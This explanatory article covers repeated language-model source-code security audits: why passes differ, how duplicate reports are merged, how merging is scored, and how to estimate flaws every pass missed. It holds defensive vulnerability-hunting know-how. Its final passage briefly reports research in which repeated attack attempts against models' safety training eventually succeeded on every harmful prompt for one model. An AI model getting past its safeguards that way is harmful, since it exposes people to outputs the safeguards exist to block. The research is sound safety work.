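# Repeated language-model security audits: duplicate findings, diminishing returns and estimates of what remains

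## What repeated audit passes produce and what counts as new

A security audit of source code is a search for mistakes that an attacker could exploit, such as a missing permission check or a buffer overflow. Human reviewers do this by reading the code, and conventional scanners do part of it by matching fixed rules. Language models now do it too. On its coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws that its Claude models had flagged in open-source software by 2 November 2026, and 5,087 findings that had been sent to the affected projects.

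Unlike a rule-based scanner, a language model does not normally give the same list of findings each time it reads the same code. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, a guide to an open-source audit framework, recommends several runs on the same code because a second run sometimes gives entirely different results. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found no model that gave consistent results over three identical runs. Auditors therefore have to decide how many times to repeat an audit and how to interpret lists that only partly agree.

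### One pass, from input to output

A pass (or run) is one complete audit of a fixed version of the code by one model, with one prompt and one harness. The harness is the software that selects code for the model, supplies the prompt and tools, and collects the results. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. The target, codenamed Conduit, is a gateway that forwards requests to language-model providers, audited at a single commit (one saved state of the code). A quick pattern search first picks out about 150 files that may hold a flaw. An agent (the model working in a loop with tools) then reads those files in batches and reports each flaw it finds, with a severity, an explanation and the files affected. In a separate session, the same model rechecks every report and labels it true, false, already fixed or uncertain.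 The reports it labels true are the output of the pass.

The harness belongs in the definition because it can change the output enormously. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, looked for bugs of all kinds in 20 code repositories. When they gave the model GPT-5.6 Luna one session per repository and a basic prompt, it reported 65 findings in total. With a harness that split each repository into small groups of files and opened a session for each group, the same model reported 2,774. (Confusingly, they call each of those sessions a pass; a full audit of one repository takes between 5 and 90 of them.)

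It matters just as much that every pass audits the same version of the code. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents audited less, a text viewer, in rounds. One round led to the repair of a file-descriptor leak, where the program fails to close a file. The next found three more paths with the same problem, and a later round found the last one. But an agent repaired the code between rounds, so each round covered a different version. The sequence alone therefore can't show whether earlier rounds overlooked a flaw or a repair introduced it.

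A second pass differs from the first even when the setup is unchanged. A language model usually picks each next piece of text at random from a weighted set of options. Even with that randomness switched off, batching and numerical precision on the server can still change the output, as a forum answer under *Two different runs give different answers* explains. Small differences then grow, because an agent that words a search differently opens different files and may never reach the one with the flaw.

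The model can also change its verdict on code that it does reach. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by scanning one version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times and giving the model the same list of 8,115 code locations each time. In 1,087 cases, a pass did not report a location that another pass had reported, and in 1,061 of those the model had examined the code and judged it harmless. These were borderline cases, since the model gave the same verdict all ten times on 93.1% of the locations.

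### From report to vulnerability

A report is one claim of a flaw as the model wrote it. Reports of the same flaw, whether from one pass or several, count as one distinct finding. The usual test is whether they share a root cause, meaning a defect that one fix would remove, though this test takes some care to apply. The number of reports can be much larger than the number of distinct findings. In the first of the ten Pillow passes, 246 "buggy" judgements referred to 138 separate code locations.

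A distinct finding may still be wrong. Black, Kass and colleagues (2011), in the NIST document *Source Code Security Analysis Tool Functional Specification Version 1.1*, define a false positive as a report of a weakness where none is present. A false negative is a weakness that the tool misses. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) give an example of a false positive in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*. One of their small test applications builds a database query from user input and passes it to a function named dbQuery. This looks like SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. But dbQuery only prints the text and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. All 25 model runs on that application reported SQL injection. Agreement between passes is therefore poor evidence that a finding is true, since a model that misreads code once may well misread it every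 time.

A confirmed finding has evidence beyond the model's own word. Galea Curmi and Wilde grade the evidence on a ladder:

- T0: the model's unverified report.
- T1: the report survives the model's own recheck.
- T2: a different model reviews it and does not refute it.
- T3: a proof of concept, a small program that triggers the flaw, works on a local copy of the code.
- T4: the same proof works on the vulnerable code and fails on the patched code.
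- T5: the maintainers (the people responsible for the project) or a public vulnerability record confirm it.

Everything below T3 rests on a model's reading of the source, so confirmation proper starts there.

A finding with a working proof may still not be a vulnerability. Black and colleagues use that word only for something that can cause a security failure in the actual system, and they note that another part of the software may completely mask a weakness. Galea Curmi and Wilde add that protections outside the source code, such as network rules, may already block an attack, and that maintainers may reasonably accept some risks.

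One recurring measure in this literature is the share of findings that turn out to be wrong. Galea Curmi and Wilde compute a false-report rate over the findings, (FP + U + B) / (TP + FP + U + B), where TP and FP are true and false positives, U is the number of unresolved findings and B is the number whose proof hit an obstacle. A classical false-positive rate would require a count of all the harmless places in the code, which nobody has for a live project.

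Recall is the share of real flaws that an audit finds. Calculating it also requires the total number of real flaws, which nobody knows, so researchers substitute a reference set. Paina and colleagues used 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed in the 18 months after the audited version. The best audit found 20.8% of them. Under the study's full harness, at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched the set. However, a panel of models judged 84% of the unmatched findings to be real bugs, so a finding outside the set is not necessarily a false positive.

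The last term is CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue. The CVE Program's *Terminology* page defines a CVE ID as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability. Its catalogue entry is a CVE record, and people loosely call either one "a CVE". Authorised organisations, many of them software suppliers, assign the IDs. Under the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), these organisations consider whether problems can be fixed independently when deciding whether to treat them as separate vulnerabilities. CVE counts are a poor measure of what an audit found. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched findings and 230 CVE records. Some maintainers ship a fix without any advisory, and one finding in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP has two CVE IDs.

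### Reading an incidence table

Suppose three passes over a small web application yield five distinct findings. An incidence table has a row for each finding and a column for each pass, with a 1 wherever the pass reported the finding.

| Distinct finding | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Passes reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. SQL injection in the user search | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B. Download page serves files outside its folder | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
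| C. No limit on login attempts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D. Any user can delete another user's upload | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| E. Notification address can point at internal servers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Findings in this pass | 3 | 3 | 3 | |
| Findings absent from all earlier passes | 3 | 1 | 1 | |

The union is the set of findings that at least one pass reported, here all five. C and E are singletons, which exactly one pass reported, and B and D are doubletons, which exactly two passes reported, so Q1 = 2 and Q2 = 2 in the usual notation. The bottom row shows that the first pass added three findings, the second added D and the third added E, so the union grows from 3 to 4 to 5. The yield curve plots the size of the union against the number of passes.

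The number of new findings each pass adds depends on the order of the columns. If passes 2 and 3 are swapped, the second pass to run adds two findings and the third adds none. A team that ran them in that order would have seen new findings stop, even though the three passes reported the same findings. In any order, the final pass adds only the findings that no other pass reported, which is why estimates of what remains depend so heavily on singletons, the findings reported by only one pass.

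Each pass reported three findings, but equal column totals don't show that the audit is stable, because the findings may differ from pass to pass. The totals would also be 3, 3 and 3 if every pass had reported A, B and C, for a union of three, or if no two passes had shared a finding, for a union of nine.

In practice, repeated audits can score about the same while finding different flaws. On Conduit, Galea Curmi and Wilde credited the model Kimi K3 with 83 confirmed security flaws in each of two passes. Only 57 were common to both, so together the passes found 109 different flaws. Across ten audits with GPT-5.6 Luna, Paina and colleagues measured a standard deviation in recall of about half a percentage point, but on average only 57% of one audit's findings appeared in another.

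Because the incidence table is built from reports, it also omits flaws that every pass missed, which would appear as rows of zeros. If A is a false positive like the dbQuery case, B to E are real, and the application contains four more real flaws that no pass reported, then pass 1 has a recall of 2 out of 8, or 25%, and the union of all the passes has a recall of 50%. All the passes reported only one finding in common, A, which is false. The statistical problem in repeated audits is to estimate how many flaws every pass missed.

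### Three meanings of "new"

Finding E is new to the audit at pass 3 because passes 1 and 2 did not report it. The table shows this kind of novelty directly, and a yield curve measures only this kind.

Even if E is new to the audit, the project's maintainers may already know about it. A user may have complained about the notification address last year, or the maintainers may have discussed it and decided to leave it alone. Conversely, the audit had already found B before pass 2, but perhaps nobody had told the maintainers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of repeat. Its ledger marks a finding as "duplicate" if it proved to be the same bug as another of the company's own findings, and as "withdrawn" if it repeats an already known issue. The company's total of findings reported to maintainers fell between its October and November 2026 updates, largely because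 many had turned out to be duplicates of its other findings. A valid finding is not necessarily new, either. Outside security firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed as valid, and Anthropic includes in that figure real bugs that it later learns someone had already reported.

In the strictest sense, a finding is "new" only if nobody else has it, including other people who run similar tools and attackers who publish nothing. A search of public records cannot establish this. On the oss-security mailing list, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that people should treat any flaw a language model discovers as already public, since someone else who asks a similar question should get a similar answer. Gutmann (2026), replying in the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, reported that Claude gave at least partly different answers to the same query over time. Bachmeyer and Gutmann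 can both be right, about different findings. Someone else with a similar setup is more likely to have finding A, which every pass reported, than finding C, which only one pass reported.

### Whether the next pass is worth running

The team with the five findings must now decide whether a fourth pass is worth running and, if it finds nothing new, what they can claim about the code.

A team deciding when to stop auditing should count an empty report as evidence only after checking that the agent read the code and found nothing, rather than giving up early. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) scored both failed runs and empty reports as misses and did not separate empty reports by cause, which is reasonable for a benchmark but not enough for that decision.

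If the pass did run properly, the lack of new findings is evidence about the setup that produced it. Each combination of model, prompt and harness has a reachable population, which is everything it would report, true or false, if run without limit. The version of Pillow that Wu and colleagues scanned contained 21 vulnerabilities that were made public and fixed only later. Their harness passed five of them to the model. The other sixteen never reached the model, mostly because no search rule pointed to them, so further passes with the same setup would have missed them too. A run of passes that add nothing can therefore support the claim that the setup has little left to report but not, by itself, the claim that the code has few flaws left.

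## Deciding when two reports describe the same flaw

Filling in an incidence table requires deciding which reports belong in the same row. Two passes seldom describe a flaw in the same words and often point to different lines, and a single report may cover several flaws. Splitting one flaw across two rows inflates the union and may make both rows look like singletons. The team may also fix only one of two different flaws but close both if they share a row.

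Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), which describes the internet company's own audit system, reports that 5,442 of the 13,841 findings in the system's central pool were duplicates. Comparing text strings or file paths did not catch them reliably, so the company built separate agents to identify duplicates.

### Matching by location

The simplest rule treats two reports as the same if they name the same file and line. A program can apply it without a language model. But a flaw often has no single line. Suppose a search page builds a database query on line 41 and runs it on line 47. If one pass reports the SQL injection at line 41 and another at line 47, the rule counts one flaw as two.

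Tal and colleagues used a rule of this kind, based on vulnerability type, file and line, to compare five identical runs of each model configuration. Of the 161 findings that matched nothing in their reference scanner's output, 80 appeared in only one run. Some of those 80 may be repeats listed under a neighbouring line or a different vulnerability type.

The rule can also merge distinct flaws. Wu and colleagues recorded findings from 14 projects in a registry that removed duplicates automatically. Five reports of stored cross-site scripting in WordPress named the same file and line. (In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker saves a script on a site and it later runs in other visitors' browsers.) The registry merged all five into one record, and the researchers had to correct the WordPress total to 18. One line can contain several flaws if, for example, it prints five stored fields that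 each need their own escaping.

Matching by function instead of line solves the problem of lines 41 and 47 if both are in the same function, but it makes wrong merges more likely. A download function that checks neither the file path nor the user's permissions has two flaws, which this rule counts as one. The rule can also still split a flaw that spans two functions. If one function passes an unchecked length to another, which copies that many bytes, one pass may report the flaw in the first function and the next pass may report it in the second.

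Wu and colleagues tried function matching on wolfSSL, an encryption library. They credited a tool with finding a known vulnerability if its report named the same file and function as the later fix. The rule agreed with earlier decisions by hand in 59 of 63 cases. In two of the four disagreements, it credited a tool with a vulnerability that the tool had not identified. The rule is good enough for a rough comparison of tools, but the researchers call it coarser than checking whether the root cause is the same.

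### Matching by crash

Some reports include an input that crashes the program. Researchers have long dealt with such duplicates in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones crash it. Thousands of inputs may trigger the same bug. Researchers usually group them by comparing stack traces, which list the functions that were active at the moment of the crash, innermost first. A stack hash condenses part of that list into a short code.

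*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) gives a small example of how stack hashing, which compares the innermost function calls at the time of a crash, can fail. The function format damages some text and passes it to prepare, which passes it to output, where the program crashes. Two other functions, f and g, both call format. If the hash covers the three innermost functions, crashes that began in f and g correctly match. If it covers five, their hashes differ and the same bug is counted twice. If it covers only two, and another faulty function also damages text before calling prepare, that separate bug is counted as the same one.

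The researchers then measured these errors on the utility cxxfilt. They built 812 versions of the program from its later history and ran 57,142 crashing inputs on each version to see which repair stopped which crash. Nine repairs accounted for nearly all of the inputs. Grouping the inputs by a hash of the top three functions on the stack split those nine bugs into 595 groups. About 16% of the hashes occurred with more than one bug, and one bug had no hash of its own, so a team that kept one input per hash could have missed that bug.

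Later work found the same pattern. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) tested a stack-hashing tool on crashes with known causes. The tool sorted crashes from eight bugs in the program xmllint into 825 groups, and crashes from a single bug in exif into 121. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes a cause of such splitting that is specific to firmware, the software built into devices. If a hardware interrupt arrives slightly later, one more function runs before the crash, and the same bug produces a different trace. The paper also describes a wrong merge, in which overflows of two different buffers corrupt the same variable.

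Adding detail to the hash makes it less likely to merge different flaws but more likely to count one flaw several times. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) contrasts a coarse "major" hash, which uses only function names and tends to group dissimilar crashes, with a "minor" hash that adds line numbers and covers the whole trace. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark for bug discovery by language models, uses the type of fault plus up to three function names. It is designed to produce a stable label rather than identify the root cause, so one defect reached along several call paths can count several times. The model gets a quick, repeatable verdict while it works, but the totals count crash signatures and will usually exceed the number of defects.

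Crash matching covers only part of an audit because some flaws don't cause a crash. If a permission check is missing, for example, the server returns a page it should have refused.

### Matching by root cause and by fix

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) identify a flaw by what they call the earliest defective operation rather than by the crash. If a driver frees a block of memory too early and two other functions later crash when they use it, both crashes count as one flaw, the early release. The rule works well when the defect is this concrete.

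Matching reports by cause works less well when they describe causes loosely. "The application does not validate its input" could describe both the SQL injection and the notification flaw in the earlier web application, but nobody would repair them together. The rule can also count one flaw as two. This happens when one report places a missing permission check in the router and another places it in the page behind the router, although a check in either place would fix the flaw.

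It is more practical to ask whether one fix would resolve both reports. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* treats two crashing inputs as the same bug if one suitably minimal fix stops both crashes. Without the requirement that the fix be minimal, almost any two flaws could count as one. In the example application, a team could close both the download flaw and the deletion flaw by removing file uploads altogether, even though the two flaws are distinct.

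Even a minimal fix leaves room for disagreement about what counts as one flaw. Galea Curmi and Wilde reproduce an advisory from Conduit in which a caller could make the gateway send its requests and credentials to any host the caller chose. An old route skipped validation, a check elsewhere covered only one spelling of a field, and the gateway followed redirects automatically. They record all this as one flaw because no single check guarded the final address, so a report about the old route and a report about the field spelling would go in the same row. But the recommended repair also includes a separate change, turning off automatic redirects, and a reviewer who planned to patch each gap separately could count three flaws.

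Whether two reports describe the same flaw depends on how the maintainers would write the repair. A team can at least be consistent by recording the smallest repair it has in mind for each distinct finding, then comparing later reports with that repair instead of with a title. If a patch and working proofs of concept already exist, the team can test the grouping directly by applying the patch and rerunning every proof in the group.

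### From a pile of reports to distinct findings

Merging by root cause starts with splitting reports that contain more than one claim. For example, "the upload module lets users read files outside the folder and delete each other's files" contains two claims, B and D in the earlier table. Each claim is compared with other reports separately and keeps a link to the original report. An unsplit report will match reports of both B and D, and may cause them all to be merged as one flaw.

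The next step is to search for likely matches, because comparing every pair of reports soon becomes impossible. N reports form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which would be almost 96 million for Cloudflare's 13,841 findings. Cloudflare instead keeps indexes of which findings mention each file, function, trust boundary and rare word. Ordinary code uses them to produce a short list of likely matches for each finding, and a model reads only that list.

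Paina and colleagues calculate six measures of similarity for each pair, including overlapping lines, similar descriptions and shared rare names in the code. A pair goes forward if it scores high enough on any one of the six. In their validation, only 2.7% of 17,177 pairs passed this filter, and all 67 true matches were among them. Pairs that fail the filter get no further check, so the thresholds should be low, and a filter that used only file and line would repeat the mistakes of location matching.

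A model or a person then judges each remaining pair. The wording of the question matters. Paina and colleagues ask whether fixing the root cause of either bug would also fix the other, and Cloudflare's agent checks whether a single fix would close several findings. Kim and colleagues give their model the written root-cause analyses and stack traces from fresh replays of each crash, but withhold the attack program's source code. The model must name the defective operation and the condition it violates. The reports stay separate unless the evidence shows a shared defect.

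Keeping two reports separate when in doubt is a sensible default for a security team, because a wrong split means an extra review for someone, while a wrong merge can hide a vulnerability. But this default inflates the number of distinct findings, and most of the extra ones will be findings that only one pass seems to have reported.

### Why chains of matches are dangerous

The obvious way to form clusters from the judge's matches is to put every two matching reports in the same cluster. If report 1 matches report 2 and report 2 matches report 3, all three become one finding, even if the judge compared reports 1 and 3 directly and labelled them different.

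Linking reports through a series of matches can group different flaws together, even when each match looks reasonable. Suppose report 1 concerns the notification address, report 2 concerns the lack of a central check on outgoing addresses, and report 3 concerns the import address. Adding a central check would resolve all three, but repairing the notification page would not fix the import page. If two reports count as a match when fixing either one would resolve the other, 1 can therefore match 2 and 2 can match 3, but 1 does not match 3. Paina and colleagues used a stricter criterion, a shared root cause, when they merged duplicates within their own reference set.

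Occasional matching errors can also merge many distinct flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws with five reports each. The 500 reports form 1,000 pairs that belong together and 123,750 that do not. If a judge finds every true match and wrongly matches only one in a thousand of the other pairs, it creates about 124 false links. If those links fall at random, chaining will typically join almost 90 of the 100 flaws into one cluster. A good search step prevents most of these false links by discarding unrelated pairs before the judge sees them, but the pairs that remain are the ones that look most alike.

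One remedy is to add a report to a cluster only if it matches every report already there. This prevents chains, but a single missed match will split a true cluster. Another is to compare each new report with one agreed description of each finding. Kim and colleagues do something similar, taking reports in the order the agent saved them and comparing each with the earlier reports judged unique. Every report in a cluster is then compared with the same description, so the cluster can't drift from one report to the next. However, the result depends on the order of the reports, and a vague first report will match later ones that a precise one would not.

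The last step is to check for both missed merges and wrong merges. To look for missed merges, the auditor takes each singleton and searches again for its nearest neighbours with looser settings. *Mjolnir* (2026), a study of firmware and chip designs, matched findings across five runs without expert labels and counted 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one run. If two of those 16 were really the same issue, merging them would lower the total to 24 and the number of singletons to 14. To look for wrong merges, the auditor reads the largest clusters and, for each one, tries to state one small repair that would close every report in it.

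### Two procedures in practice

Galea Curmi and Wilde merged reports from 24 model configurations, each run twice on Conduit, and from their other experiments on the same code. They call matching reports the hardest part of scaling the study. They split bundled reports into single claims and searched for possible matches by file, line, title and description. A mapping step then assigned each claim to an existing identity, their term for a distinct finding, or proposed a new one. Other models reviewed disputed boundaries, and reviews against the source code settled the remaining conflicts.

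The procedure keeps every link from a report to its identity, so an auditor who later decides that an identity contains two flaws can divide the original reports between them. It counts each run at most once per identity, however many times the run reported it, as an incidence table requires.

The final list contains 1,091 identities, of which 841 are true positives, 243 are false positives and 7 are uncertain. Keeping the false positives saves work because when another model makes the same mistaken claim, the claim maps to an identity that reviewers have already rejected, and nobody has to investigate it again.

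Merging duplicates also lowered the count of true flaws that models discarded when rechecking their own reports. In one part of the study, models explicitly rejected 1,232 of their reports, and later review found that 680 of these were true. But a model had often rejected a second copy of a flaw while keeping the first. Merging reports within each run left 455 distinct flaws that the models had rejected and not kept elsewhere.

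The final audits also found errors. One of them reduced 25 rejected or uncertain records to 19 identities. Some repeats were predictable because the prompt for the models' own recheck defined two findings as duplicates only if they shared a file and location. Under the one-fix rule used for the final list, reports from different places in the code can describe the same flaw. A team that uses both rules, as this study did, needs the later mapping to merge duplicates that the recheck misses.

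Fuzzing Brain finished fourth in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated systems that find and repair vulnerabilities, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system identified duplicates. It gave each crash a signature, usually the source file and line where the program crashed, and automatically treated crashes with the same signature as duplicates. If the signatures differed, three language models compared the crash reports, and the system marked the crashes as duplicates if at least two of the models agreed that they were.

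The models could therefore add merges but never undo one. Two different bugs that crashed on the same line of a shared copying routine would be merged before any model read about them. This made sense in the contest, where redundant submissions lowered a team's score. But in an audit that aims to find everything, a wrong merge is worse than a duplicate because it can hide a bug.

A majority vote of three models also helps less if the models make the same mistakes. If each model were wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time if their errors were independent, but still 10% of the time if all three misjudged the same crash reports.

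Fuzzing Brain treated patches differently, since different patches may be legitimate attempts to repair the same vulnerability. It discarded a patch if its text differed from another's by fewer than ten single-character edits, or if it arrived within three seconds of another for the same crash signature. It also submitted no more than five patches per vulnerability. These rules limit the number of submissions but don't establish whether two patches repair the same defect, so they aren't suitable for counting flaws.

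### Scoring a merging method

To measure how well a method merges reports, someone has to group a sample by hand and compare the method's groups with the hand-made ones. The standard comparison uses pairs of reports. Pairwise precision is the share of the pairs grouped by the method that describe the same flaw. Pairwise recall is the share of all pairs describing the same flaw that the method grouped.

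Three passes over the web application in the earlier table produced nine reports. Suppose a merging method counted the third report of A, the SQL injection, as a separate flaw and wrongly combined B and D because both concern uploaded files.

| Pass | Flaw, labelled by hand | Group chosen by the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 |
| 2 | A | 1 |
| 3 | A | 2 |
| 1 | B | 3 |
| 2 | B | 3 |
| 2 | D | 3 |
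| 3 | D | 3 |
| 1 | C | 4 |
| 3 | E | 5 |

Matching by hand finds five pairs of reports that describe the same flaw: three pairs for A, one for B and one for D. The method matches seven pairs, one in group 1 and six in group 3. Three of those seven are correct, so precision is 3/7, or 43%, and recall is 3/5, or 60%.

The method still reports the correct total of five distinct findings because the missed merge and the wrong merge cancel out. But it counts three singletons instead of two, and one doubleton instead of two. Estimates of what remains use those two counts, so they can be wrong even when the total is correct.

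Herter and colleagues use a different pair of measures. Purity is the share of a group's reports that belong to its most common flaw, averaged over all groups. Inverse purity is the largest share of a flaw's reports placed in any one group, averaged over all flaws. Both averages are weighted by size. In the example, purity is 7/9 (78%) and inverse purity is 8/9 (89%), much higher than the 43% and 60% that the other pair of measures gives for the same grouping. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same measure.

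The two measures show which way a method errs. Across 14 test programs, the stack-hashing tool had an average purity of 98% but an inverse purity of only 69%, so it rarely grouped different bugs together but often split one bug across several groups. GPTrace uses a language model to turn crash data into lists of numbers, then groups the crashes whose numbers are close. It reached 98% purity and 94% inverse purity.

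Accuracy is not a very useful measure here because almost all pairs of reports describe different flaws. Paina and colleagues had 67 matches among 17,177 pairs, so a program that always answered "different" would be right 99.6% of the time and never merge anything. For the same reason, a random sample of pairs will contain hardly any matches. A better approach is to choose a few components of the code, label every report about them, and score all the resulting pairs. This sample also includes matches that the search step missed.

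Language models have done well on tests of this kind. The judge that Paina and colleagues used averaged 98.8% precision and 97.6% recall over five runs. In each run, it found 65 or 66 of the 67 matches and added at most one false match. Kim and colleagues gave their judge 48 reproductions of ten known bugs, and it correctly sorted them into ten groups. Comparing stack traces within each bug produced 20 groups.

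*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a model to judge whether findings matched known vulnerabilities. The model agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 cases, and both disagreements were matches it had rejected. The researchers also checked every match it accepted in the full evaluation and found one error. The model's mistakes were mostly missed matches. However, comparing a finding with a documented vulnerability is probably easier than comparing two loosely written reports.

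These samples are small, and the figures from Paina and colleagues describe single pairs, before any clustering. Clustering can make precision much lower. In the imagined case of 100 flaws and 124 false links, the judge's pairwise precision is 89%. After chaining, the giant cluster alone contains more than 90,000 pairs, nearly all of them wrong, and precision falls to about 1%. A team should therefore score both the judge's pairwise decisions and the final clusters.

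Accurate merging also costs money. Paina and colleagues put the cost of their matching method at $5 to $8 per 1,000 findings. At that rate, matching the 2,774 findings from one GPT-5.6 Luna audit, which itself cost $15, would cost about $14 to $22.

The hand labels need checking as well. The crash collection that Herter and colleagues used came with 61 labels, each meant to represent one bug. Its creators had already noticed that some labels shared a root cause, and Herter and colleagues found another label that contained only inputs already filed under other labels. Correcting these left 54 labels. Scoring against the original 61 would have penalized a method for correctly merging the duplicates.

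## Measuring how fast new findings run out

Once a team has merged its reports, it can count how many new findings each pass added. These counts depend on the order of the passes, so they are an unreliable basis for deciding when to stop. Averaging over every possible order removes that dependence, but the resulting yield curve is still hard to interpret. A nearly flat curve can mean that few findings remain, or that many remain and each pass has only a small chance of reporting any one of them.

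### Drawing the curve

The team first freezes the code and the setup, though the setup is hard to freeze with hosted models. Cloudflare warns that providers can change a model's settings, such as its effort level, without changing its version. Running all the passes within a few days limits that risk.

No pass may see the results of another. This rules out shared memory, notes left in the repository and access to an issue tracker that contains earlier reports. Cloudflare's harness deliberately uses earlier results to direct later work. One agent looks for areas that earlier tasks covered thinly and adds new tasks for them, and another rewrites queued prompts after repeated misses. This may well be a better way to find flaws, but it can't produce a yield curve in this sense, because the setup changes as the flaws run out.

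Failed passes need to be rerun. Cloudflare found that an API error sometimes arrives as ordinary text in a response marked successful, so a harness that checks only the status code records an audit with no findings. A few of these false empty results would make the curve look flatter than it is.

After all the passes finish, the team merges their reports, using the same rule for every pass, and fills in the incidence table. It then calculates the average union for each number of passes. Suppose n of the T passes reported a particular finding. Among all the ways to choose t of the T passes, the share that misses the finding is C(T − n, t) / C(T, t), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. The average union of t passes is the sum, over all findings, of one minus that share.

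In the web application with three passes, each pass reported three findings. Passes 1 and 2 together reported four distinct findings, passes 1 and 3 reported five, and passes 2 and 3 reported four, an average of 4.33. All three together reported five. Averaged over all possible orders, the first pass therefore adds 3 findings, the second adds 1.33 and the third adds 0.67.

The last of those gains can be calculated from just the number of singletons, Q1, and the number of passes, T. The final pass adds only singletons, and each singleton's one pass comes last in 1 out of every T orders, so the average gain of the final pass is Q1/T, here 2/3.

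Averaging removes the effect of the order of the passes, but not the chance variation in what they found. Ten passes contain 120 different sets of three, but all 120 draw on the same ten passes, so another ten could give a somewhat different curve.

### The expected shape

Suppose one pass reports a particular flaw with detection probability p, and the passes are independent. One pass misses the flaw with probability 1 − p, and t passes all miss it with probability (1 − p)^t. At least one of them reports it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t. Adding this up over all flaws, each with its own p, gives the expected size of the union after t passes:

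U(t) = Σ [1 − (1 − p)^t]

The sum covers the whole reachable population, including false positives. The formula does not require flaws to be found independently. If several flaws tend to turn up in the same pass, results vary more from pass to pass, but the expected curve does not change.

A flaw is new on pass t if every earlier pass missed it and this one reports it. The expected gain, meaning the expected number of new flaws, is therefore Σ p(1 − p)^(t − 1), where p is a flaw's chance of being reported on any one pass and the sum is over all flaws. If all flaws have the same p, each expected gain is 1 − p times the one before, so the first two are enough to calculate the rest. For example, with 100 flaws and p = 0.5, the expected gains are 50, 25, 12.5 and so on.

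In a real audit, some flaws are much easier to find than others. The toy audit here has 100 flaws, of which 50 are easy (detection probability p = 0.8) and 50 are hard (p = 0.05). The last column shows what would happen if all 100 flaws had the average detection probability, 0.425.

| Pass | New easy flaws | New hard flaws | All new flaws | If every p were 0.425 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 2.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
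| 2 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Still missing | 0.0 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 6.3 |

New findings appear to run out sooner in the mixed audit, but about 39 flaws remain after five passes, compared with six if all flaws were equally easy to find. Almost all the flaws found in the first three passes were easy to find, and no easy ones are left. Finding half of the hard flaws takes 14 passes, and finding 90% takes 45.

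After three passes with gains of 42.5, 10.4 and 3.9 findings, 43 flaws remain. A team that assumed the gains would keep shrinking at the latest rate would expect only about two more findings in total. The gains instead nearly level off, from 2.5 on the fourth pass to 2.1 on the fifth, which is a warning that the estimate is too low. But these gains are averages, and the counts in a single audit vary around them. The fifth pass has about a 12% chance of adding nothing.

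For any given average per-pass detection probability p, two or more passes are expected to find the most distinct flaws when p is the same for every flaw. A team that assumes equal p when p actually varies will therefore overestimate the share of reachable flaws its passes have found.

### Long tails

Two groups of flaws are still a simplification. A more realistic model draws each p from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The smaller a is, the more flaws have a p close to zero. The share of flaws that t passes are expected to miss is then approximately

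Γ(a + b) / Γ(b) × t^(−a)

for large t, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The missing share now shrinks as a power of the number of passes instead of by a constant factor per pass.

When a = b = 1, every value of p is equally likely, and t passes miss 1/(t + 1) of the flaws on average. With 100 flaws, the first five passes would find about 50, 16.7, 8.3, 5 and 3.3 new ones, leaving about 17. About nine would remain after ten passes. If every flaw instead had p = 0.5, which is the average p in the first case, about three would remain after five passes and probably none after ten. In the long run, halving the number of remaining flaws requires doubling the total number of passes when a = 1 and quadrupling it when a = 0.5.

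The same mathematics appears in research on giving a language model many attempts at a set of problems, where each problem corresponds to a flaw. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted the beta model to published results on mathematics and coding and found an exponent of about 0.35. With that exponent, halving the share of unsolved problems takes about seven times as many attempts.

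The chance of failing any one problem falls by a constant factor with each attempt, but the average failure rate across problems can fall much more slowly, following a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed both patterns in the same data, which included 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts used to attack models' safety training. The average fell more slowly because a few items with tiny success probabilities came to account for most of the remaining failures. They also proved that the average follows a power law only if the distribution of success probabilities also follows one near zero, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) restates the result for any distribution with that property. One model, Llama 3 8B, was an exception because the attacks eventually succeeded on every prompt, so there was no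 group of nearly impossible items to slow the decline.

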